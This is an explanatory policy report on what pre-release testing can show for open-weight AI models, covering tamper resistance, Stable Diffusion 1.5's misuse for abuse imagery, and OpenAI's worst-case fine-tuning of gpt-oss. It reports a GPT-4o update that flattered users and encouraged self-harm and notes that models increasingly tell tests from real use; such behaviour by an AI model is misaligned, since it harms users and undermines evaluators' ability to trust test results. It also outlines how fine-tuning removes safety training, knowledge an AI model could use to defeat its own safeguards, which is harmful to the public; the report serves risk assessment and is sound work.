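# Open-weight AI releases: what testing before release can and cannot show

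## What a release test must show when anyone can download the model

The AI models behind today's chatbots and image generators are stored as numbers called weights, which hold what a model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the public use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). It is open-weight if the developer publishes the weights for download. "Open source" is a stricter label that usually also requires code, documentation and a permissive licence.

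The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, lists seven levels of access to AI models. They range from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and data are published without restriction. A developer making a release decision chooses one of these levels. It can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once other people have downloaded them.

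Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study a model they could never afford to train, lets a hospital run it without sending patient data to anyone, and lets speakers of a small language adapt it to their needs. Adapting usually means fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data or tasks, at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful, so developers commonly test before they publish. They score the model on dangerous subject matter, ask experts to provoke bad behaviour from it (red teaming), or measure whether it helps people carry out a harmful task. Developers largely decide for themselves how much to test and what result is good enough. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a decision that rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards.

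### What a closed developer controls

Every test result comes from a particular deployment context, meaning who uses the model, for what, with which tools and under which safeguards. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Developers train others into the model during post-training, the stage after a base model's training on its main body of data, when it learns, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. The developer of a closed model decides most of this context.

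| Control | With a closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The developer can vet customers and close accounts | Anyone with a copy can use it and pass it on |
| Filters | Every request and answer can go through the developer's filters | Users decide whether to run a filter at all |
| The model | Users meet the version the testers examined | Users can retrain it, compress it or merge it with another |
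| Monitoring | Staff can look for misuse that the tests missed | The developer cannot see private use |
| Withdrawal | The developer can repair or remove a faulty version | Existing copies go on working |

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its hosted model gives beginners no useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It can recruit beginners, give them the same interface and filters its customers will have, and measure how far they get. The result applies to customers because they use the same model under the same conditions. If someone later finds a way around the filters, the developer can detect the problem and fix it, so the claim only has to hold until the next fix.

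In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could not withdraw that model in the same way.

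A closed release gives the developer less control than the table suggests. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and some companies sell access to fine-tuning, which customers have used to override the safety training of hosted models. Thieves could also take the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. These weaknesses reduce the support a test gives for a closed release, but the developer can still respond.

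### What publication removes

External filters are the first safeguard lost, because anyone running the model at home can leave them out. The developer also has no user account to suspend. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency of the US Department of Commerce, pointed out that a hosting site can take the weights down, but people who already have them can keep sharing them. Removal still stops many casual users, though it does little against a determined one.

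Safeguards inside the weights last only slightly longer. Researchers call the effort needed to undo a safeguard by changing the weights "tamper resistance". Papers that propose a new defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Users can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data.

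Once anyone can download a model, the version people use may not be the one the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a model that passes its evaluation but is then turned into derivatives that would have failed, with no mechanism for evaluating any of them before use. Each derivative can be the starting point for more. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that a developer must reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" instead of a single deployed system. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so this more demanding standard has the support of a company with a commercial interest in open release.

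Tse and colleagues also sort the people who might misuse a release into four tiers. Ordinary users leave the model unchanged and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers fine-tune it with public tools on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the model developer's. The tiers are useful for seeing how one group's work can help another. A professional team can strip the safeguards once and upload the result, after which an ordinary user only needs to download it.

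### The two claims, stated exactly

Write R(m, c) for the risk that model m poses in deployment context c, and L for the most risk the developer will accept. Let M be the tested model and c₀ the context in which its developer will offer it. The claim behind a closed release is then:

R(M, c₀) ≤ L

The claim behind an open-weight release is:

R(v, c) ≤ L, for every v in V(M, B, t), every c in C(t) and every date t from release onwards

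V(M, B, t) is the set of models that somebody could make from M at date t with a budget B of money, computing power, data and skill. It includes M itself. C(t) is the set of contexts available at that date, including every tool and every other model that a user could attach. The highest risk anywhere in these sets has to stay at or below L.

The open claim needs the budget B because without a limit it would be false of every release, harmless ones included. Enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and somebody with unlimited means could train a dangerous model from nothing. The date matters because both sets grow after release, as computing gets cheaper and people develop new tools and models to attach and new methods of getting more out of old weights. Some small interventions, such as fine-tuning on a few examples or letting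 a model reason for longer, have already raised models' scores well above those advertised.

A test covers only a few of the variants that people could make from a model's weights. One success proves that an ability exists, and it exists in every copy because all copies of the weights are identical. A failure proves much less, because a variant the developer didn't try might succeed. The highest score among the tested variants is therefore a lower bound on the highest score among all reachable variants, and may be well below it.

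Even for a single variant, a test score may understate what the model can do. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A poor harness can make a capable model look incapable. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

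Testing more variants helps because simulated tampering gives a higher, more informative lower bound on what attackers could reach than ordinary testing does. Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour, but the result is an upper bound only if the developer's team attacked the model at least as well as anyone outside will. That assumption may be reasonable for some budgets, but it needs its own argument.

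A developer cannot test every attack. A standard fine-tuning attack varies in its data, learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and a defence that holds against one setting can fail against another. Attackers may also prune the network, edit it, merge it with another model, store its weights at lower precision or use its outputs to train a new model. Casper and colleagues judge that exhaustive testing would take too much computation, and say researchers do not yet know which attacks a sound test needs and which are redundant.

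Most developers test far less than they could. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation criteria, and most met none.

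### How many failures would be enough?

A small calculation shows how quickly the open claim outgrows ordinary test sizes. Imagine that a developer sets its model one harmful task 300 times and the model fails every time. The true success rate p need not be zero. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, one looks for the p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

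(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

So the test rules out success rates above about 1%. For many purposes that is a respectable result. Now let people outside the company make 10,000 attempts. At a rate of 1% they would succeed about 100 times. If the developer wants the chance of even a single success to stay below 5%, it needs a much lower rate:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, which gives p ≤ 0.000005, or about 0.0005%

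To establish a rate that low at 95% confidence, the developer would need about 584,000 trials without one success. Each outside attempt requires roughly 58 clean trials, so the 300 trials in the example cover five attempts. Ten thousand attempts is a reasonable figure, since it would mean one hostile attempt for every 300 downloads of gpt-oss-120b in a single month.

A hosted model may also face 10,000 attempts, and the arithmetic is the same. But its developer can notice the first success and change something before the second. With public weights, other people are likely to copy the first success.

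The calculation is crude because it treats all attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. It understates the risk by ignoring that attackers learn from each other. Once one person publishes a method or a model with its safeguards removed, everyone's success rate jumps, so the number of attempts may matter less than the quality of the best one. The calculation also overstates the risk in some ways, because most attackers are weak. Many lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, the largest models need expensive hardware, and a harmful answer from the model may be useless if the next step requires a laboratory. An expert team with a good harness may also succeed far more often than the typical outsider, in which case its 300 failures are stronger evidence than 300 failures by amateurs.

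Developers can also learn from how a model fails, which a simple count of failures ignores. If the task has ten steps and the model never gets past the second, the evidence of inability is much stronger than if it regularly reaches the ninth. No serious developer would run 584,000 identical trials, so developers would have to rely on this kind of evidence, together with assumptions about attackers that no number of trials can check.

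### Why inability carries most of the weight

A developer can defend a release by arguing that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model, or that the model cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards, which is called the inability argument. Developers of closed models use both arguments, and can fall back on safeguards when inability becomes doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

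An open-weight developer with the same test result has few other protections to rely on, because users can remove the filters and train away the refusals. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Built-in safeguards still help against accidents and unskilled users to some extent, and defences elsewhere in society, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, continue to work. But if the harm is grave and a capable attacker is plausible, the case for publication has to rest mostly on what the model cannot do.

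The test must also show that the model would still lack the ability after fine-tuning. A released version's failure at a task is no reassurance if a few hours of fine-tuning would change that. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, and to set the threshold for a dangerous ability lower than they would for a closed model. For the same reason, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trains the model to develop harmful abilities and then measures them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

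As models improve, developers find it harder to argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops closed models, said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could assist moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Zhang cites this admission and notes that it followed extensive evaluation. Anthropic still released the model, but kept its weights closed. For an open-weight developer, a similar result would undercut the main argument for publishing the weights.

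### Is there a ceiling to measure?

Some researchers doubt that testing the model is the right way to settle the matter. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their clearest example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm lies in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore ensure that a model never writes a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails.

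The two Princeton researchers extend the point to biology and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs answered are about general biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading frame himself. The exceptions are outputs that are bad in any context, such as sexual images of children. For everything else, the researchers want defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. They think it is not worth testing whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes", and that red teaming should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

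*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies directly to the essay. It accepts many of the essay's points but argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. The worst-case approach of OpenAI and of Tse and colleagues rests on a more ambitious answer. Harm may depend on context, but a person cannot get an ability from a model in any context if neither the model nor any affordable modification of it has that ability. On this view, a developer can estimate the upper limit of a model's ability, and if that limit is low enough, it doesn't matter which contexts the model is used in.

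The two positions are partly about different cases. A ceiling is useless against phishing, where the ability is common and only the purpose is bad, because any competent model is above it. A ceiling is useful where a harmful project has a bottleneck, a step so difficult that failing at it stops the project. If no reachable variant of a model can help with that step, its developer need not guess who will download it or why. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies again when the bottleneck is general skill. A model good enough to troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work will probably be of some use in harmful work too, and no test will separate the two.

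They also argue that a developer does not benefit from building the most powerful attack it can, because success would oblige it to admit that it is releasing a model usable for that attack. This gives the developer a reason to stop eliciting early, and if it does, its failure to produce the attack is weak evidence that the model is incapable of it. They propose that third parties lead the testing.

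In their March 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open and closed release might not differ much in safety, and cited work that found the added risk of open models in automated vulnerability detection to be low. By April 2026, Anthropic was withholding a model, Mythos, from the public because of its cyberattack capabilities. The essay's argument about context still holds, but its estimate of risk needs to be redone for current models.

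### Four ways to narrow the claim

Nobody can test every variant of a model in every context at every later date. Proposals for open-weight release therefore try to narrow the claim that testing must support, or to make more of that claim testable.

Developers can set the budget B by **bounding the attacker**. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker in writing before any testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance. The description covers six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers can then report "no success by attackers of this kind", which other people can check and dispute. However, less skilled attackers can use the work of more skilled ones, so a bound based on amateurs fails once a professional publishes their work.

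They can also **compare the model with existing models and other tools** to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to what these already make possible. A model may be dangerous in absolute terms and still add little risk. The developer of Inkling, a 2026 open-weight model, reasoned this way. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself.

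A third approach is to **limit what the model learns** by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as Deep Ignorance did. This acts on the set V. Fine-tuning can easily restore an ability that post-training only suppressed, but if the model never acquired the ability, an attacker must supply the missing knowledge.

Finally, developers can **widen access in steps**. In a staged release, a model might go first to vetted testers, then to a hosted service, and only then to the public as weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on the risk in context. Each stage before the weights are public lets the developer watch real use while it can still change its plans. Casper and colleagues point out that a hosted service can include fine-tuning, and that a developer using it to rehearse an open release would want to leave customers'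 training data unrestricted, to see what people will do with the weights. The rehearsal is limited because an attacker who expects the weights next month has good reason to wait for them, and because a hosted service does not let customers prune, merge or edit the model.

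## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a harm found after release

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that generate pictures from written descriptions. Runway, a New York AI company, and the CompVis research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich developed the first versions, using computing power supplied by Stability AI. Version 1.4 appeared in August 2022 and version 1.5 in October, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*. Training version 1.4 took more than 250 high-end processors about a month and cost roughly $600,000. The weights filled only 4.2 gigabytes and ran on cheap home hardware, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time.

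Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it over intellectual property, but soon withdrew the request. Runway's chief executive posted a statement in the public thread about the dispute, *Report : Legal issue(s)*, naming the licence, denying any breach and thanking Stability AI for the computing power, but not mentioning safety tests. The licence, as one user quoted it, gave everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, alter and redistribute the model, subject to its terms. Those terms did not allow illegal images. The August version came with a filter for explicit images, but a commenter in the thread pointed out that people had learned to turn it off "in no time".

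At least one person warned of the danger to children before Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022. On 22 September, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the White House urging it to restrict models of this kind. She thought people had probably already used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images of minors, and added that nobody could know how many because the model ran on private computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) criticised her letter.

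### What researchers found in 2023

In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, published *Generative ML and CSAM*. The report gave evidence that offenders were using open image models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) puts photorealistic AI images at less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities in June 2023, and at around 1% in a later update. Over the same period, the share of sampled AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8%.

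Researchers at first believed the ability came from combining two things the models had learned separately, adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). In December 2023, Thiel identified a second possible source in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He found suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images and captions, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, then used similarity searches and automatic classifiers to find further candidates. He found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008 (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). The researchers did not view the images themselves. They reported matches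 to the US child protection centre NCMEC, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where it could (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

Thiel found abuse material in the training data, but this doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from those images, which numbered a few thousand at most among billions. Thorn still considers it possible either that a model learns the forbidden content directly or that it combines permitted content. Deleting the known abuse images is necessary for the sake of the victims, but it may not remove the ability. Removing every picture of a child instead is difficult. Cretu (2025) and seven co-authors found that current detection tools miss some of these pictures, and that a model trained on the filtered data could still produce a harmless stand-in for the prohibited image.

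### The model that offenders used

By 2024, the most popular tools in the offender communities that Thorn studied were modified versions of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that Runway had published. Other people had trained them further on sexually explicit images of adults. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these versions, and no company backed them.

Offenders then added their own files to the model. A user can train a small set of extra numbers that changes what a model produces without changing its original weights. The resulting file is easy to share, works offline and can steer the model towards a particular person or type of image. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and has it removed from the internet, describes this practice in *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts counted 202 custom models on a single forum in December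 2025, including some trained on images of identified victims.

The harmful system could therefore have three makers: Runway and its partners for the base model, a hobbyist for the retrained version, and an offender for the add-on. Thorn calls version 1.5 "definitively capable" of producing abuse imagery, so testers could have found a problem in the base model alone. But they could not have tested how realistic the images from later combinations would be, or whether those images would reproduce the faces of real children.

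Most modifications of image models are unrelated to abuse. Stability AI (2024), in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, gave the US government examples that included Broadway designers, architects and researchers working on medical diagnosis. As of February 2024, the company counted 2,036 public variants of SDXL, one of its later image models, by 1,417 outside developers. The count excludes private variants. The company was arguing against direct regulation of open models, so it had reason to stress useful modifications. But it conceded that the original developers may have "limited visibility or control" over what others do with their models, and that the full range of uses is hard to anticipate.

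### A cleaner successor that users could decline

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, a month after version 1.5, with more heavily filtered training data. The Decoder reported that the filtering was supposed to make it safer. One commenter in the Hugging Face thread had already predicted that restrictions in later versions would lead fewer users to upgrade.

Many users disliked the filtered versions and kept the old one. More than a year later, the Stanford researchers still identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", as quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Users could choose whether to switch, and those who wanted to make explicit images had the most reason to keep the old version.

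This history provides little evidence about how well the filtering worked. Someone who wanted explicit images in 2023 didn't need to retrain version 2.0, because they could download version 1.5 for free. It would have shown whether offenders would restore the ability to make such images to a filtered model, and how difficult that would have been, only if the filtered model had been the only one available.

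### Taking it back

In December 2023 the Stanford researchers called for an end to the distribution of models based on version 1.5. The official copy stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024, about 22 months after its release. Runway removed it days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why it was still there. According to ABC News, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of code and models it no longer maintained. The company did not present it as a safety recall.

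Other copies remained. When Thorn published its case study in November 2024, it knew of no similar action on GitHub or on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that Stable Diffusion 1.5 "still circulates widely". The removal may have discouraged casual users, but none of these accounts measures that.

Recalls of related material had similar results. LAION, the nonprofit behind the image index, took down its datasets after Thiel's report, but Thorn later found what appeared to be another copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face, which disabled it once notified. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version of the index, with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse imagery removed. This did not change the models already trained on the old version, and Thiel asked for these "tainted models" to be withdrawn next. In 2025 Civitai,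 under pressure from payment processors, banned models that imitate real people. Its users organised to save them, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Those models mostly posed a different problem from version 1.5, but they show that a determined community can keep models available when it has notice of a removal.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The IWF's latest full-year counts are for 2025. They measure different things, and their growth rates differ greatly.

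| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 |

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives the growth in its total as 14%, and the 2024 figure of about 7,000 is calculated from that percentage. The counts of reports appear in the charity's summary of The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the total of 8,029 includes all the videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third while the number of videos grew more than 260-fold.

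None of these numbers estimates how much material exists. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the video count depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports, and also points to the spread of open-source video models during 2025. Analysts must also decide whether each item is synthetic. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that they look for visible mistakes, among other signs. The count is therefore likely to miss some of the most convincing images. IWF also cannot see most of the material that offenders keep on their own machines or exchange over encrypted networks.

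The available sources rank the tools used for this abuse but don't give the percentage that relies on open models. The IWF wrote in March 2026 that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders generating such material. Casper and colleagues, writing the same month, call modified open-weight image models the most common tools for it. The IWF's analysts have also seen some dark web forums ban members who use hosted services, for fear that the provider could trace them. This supports the view that openness itself matters to these offenders, since they are avoiding the monitoring that a closed developer can do. However, this evidence concerns organised and cautious offenders. People who misuse commercial "nudify" apps, which make a clothed person appear naked, may behave quite differently, so the ranking shouldn't be applied to them. The 2026 statements also don't give the share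 of current material that comes from version 1.5 rather than newer open models.

### Would a better list of hazards have been enough?

Runway announced Stable Diffusion 1.5 without reporting any test for a hazard that a member of Congress had just named. Users then modified the model in ways nobody had tested, and once the harm was known, nobody could withdraw the copies.

One reply is that the developers only needed a better list of hazards. If the list had included abuse imagery, they would have tested for it, seen the result and kept the weights private, leaving no variants and nothing to recall. It is true that this test was missing, and Thorn's verdict on the base model suggests that it would have found the problem.

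This test is hard to run directly. UK law makes it a crime to generate this material, even when it is wholly synthetic, so a developer there could not test its model by prompting it for such images. Cretu's team used a stand-in for ethical reasons. The IWF has welcomed a government measure that would let designated bodies test models for this hazard. Until such arrangements exist, developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model has learned both adult sexual content and the appearance of children.

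The reply is weaker on modification. A developer that found the hazard would probably have cleaned its data and released the model anyway, much as Stability AI did with version 2.0. Thorn thinks that even good data practices by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had followed them too. Thorn bases this judgement on how offenders behave, and nobody has tested it on this model. *Deep Ignorance* examined the equivalent question about dangerous knowledge in language models. A developer could add "retraining on explicit images" to its list of harmful uses, but the list would not help it choose which modifications to build and test.

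Because an open release can't be undone, a list of harms to test for helps only if it is complete on the day of release. The Stanford and Thorn report on the misuse of version 1.5 came eight months after the model's release, and Thiel's findings about the training data came six months after that. By then Runway could delete only its own copy, and version 1.4, from the same line of models, had been public since before Eshoo wrote her letter.

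## gpt-oss: estimating the worst a modified model can do

Outsiders built the harmful versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and researchers studied them afterwards. A developer can instead run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it makes and studies harmful versions of its own model before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, and described the work in enough detail for others to examine its reasoning.

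OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs as little as 16 gigabytes. Both handle only text, though users can connect them to a web browser or let them run code. OpenAI concentrated its risk tests on the larger model because it was more capable.

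Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would not use that version, so the researchers set out to measure what gpt-oss could do after being trained for harm.

OpenAI judged the release under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High in all three areas. OpenAI then concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune the model up to High in biology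 or cybersecurity, and that its release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

### Training the harmful versions

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on the finished model. To simulate this attack, the researchers used the system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

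OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss in further training for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. One of the versions tested had only this further training.

For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. It also had the model look for mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments, because early trials had shown this to be its weakest area. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI kept all these versions private and published only an outline of the method.

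The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from o3 with clever prompts. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Biology: the same weights, from zero to above the experts

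One test asked for long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown that the model, slightly altered, could outperform experts on this task.

The other three main tests were harder for the model.

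| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts; no clear difference from the three rival open models |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people usually gain from practice or colleagues | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two baselines; close to o3 and Kimi K2 |
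| ProtocolQA | Explain how to correct faulty versions of published protocols | 42% for the median expert; 54% as the higher baseline | Below both baselines and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find faults in protocols that are not available online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the baseline and o3; clearly above the rival open models |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile of the scientists who took the test. For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves and made up three faults for each. Twelve other experts provided the human baseline. The model could not have memorised the answers from the web, so its failure to match the experts is more informative than a failure on an old public test would be. The same is true of its clear lead over the rival open models, which makes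 OpenAI's claim that others had nearly caught up weakest for this kind of hands-on knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI's model card names o3 as the highest scorer. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released one, so the figures need not match exactly. Either way, the two models scored about the same.

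SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further automated tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and questioned it by hand. It rated the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. The summary "below o3" therefore describes the results of OpenAI's own tests better than those of SecureBio's automated tests.

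Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with far less than a million dollars could do both, at least crudely, and might get most of the benefit, so the high cost of the simulated attack offers only limited reassurance.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved some of the other biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology texts might therefore see little quick improvement. But they did not test restoring the filtered documents, which they list as a possible route to further gains.

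### Cybersecurity: little gain from more training

The researchers kept the professional-level hacking challenges out of the training set and used them for the final test. They ran each challenge 16 times and estimated the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. The specially trained model scored three percentage points below o3. It scored slightly above the original gpt-oss, but within the margin of error. Several other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions, each added no more than four points.

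An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores, where k is the number of attempts:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. When α = 1, attempts are independent. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. If α were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, those attempts would be worth about 19 independent ones. The researchers thought that making 367 attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching copies of public software for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone who wanted to break into a live system unnoticed.

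The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack in several steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. Real companies' networks are more complex, so a model that fails on these ranges would probably fail on a real network too. But OpenAI ran only 30 trials for each evaluation, and 30 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker making 12 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of at least one success. The true rate is probably much lower, because the models failed in every range, but 30 trials are too few to establish that.

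The two published accounts support different conclusions about how close the models came to succeeding. OpenAI gave them a rough plan of attack in some trials, and according to the model card they still failed every time. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which suggests that some succeeded with help. A model that fails even with a plan is much further from carrying out an attack than one that needs only the plan.

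The researchers also looked at why the cyber model failed and found that it often misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned a promising approach too early. They describe these as weaknesses in general competence rather than gaps in hacking knowledge, so they were not surprised that training on more hacking puzzles did little. But the harness can make up for some of these weaknesses, for example by tracking time or restarting an abandoned approach.

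### From "below o3" to a decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after the worst-case fine-tuning. For that conclusion to cover every version an attacker could make, five things would have to be true:

1. OpenAI trained the model for harm at least as well as any relevant attacker could.
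2. The methods available in 2025 give a fair estimate of what later methods will achieve.
3. Biology and cybersecurity cover the severe harms that fine-tuning could make possible.
4. A model that does badly on the tests would be of little help in a real attack.
5. The fine-tuned model is less capable than o3, and o3 is below High.

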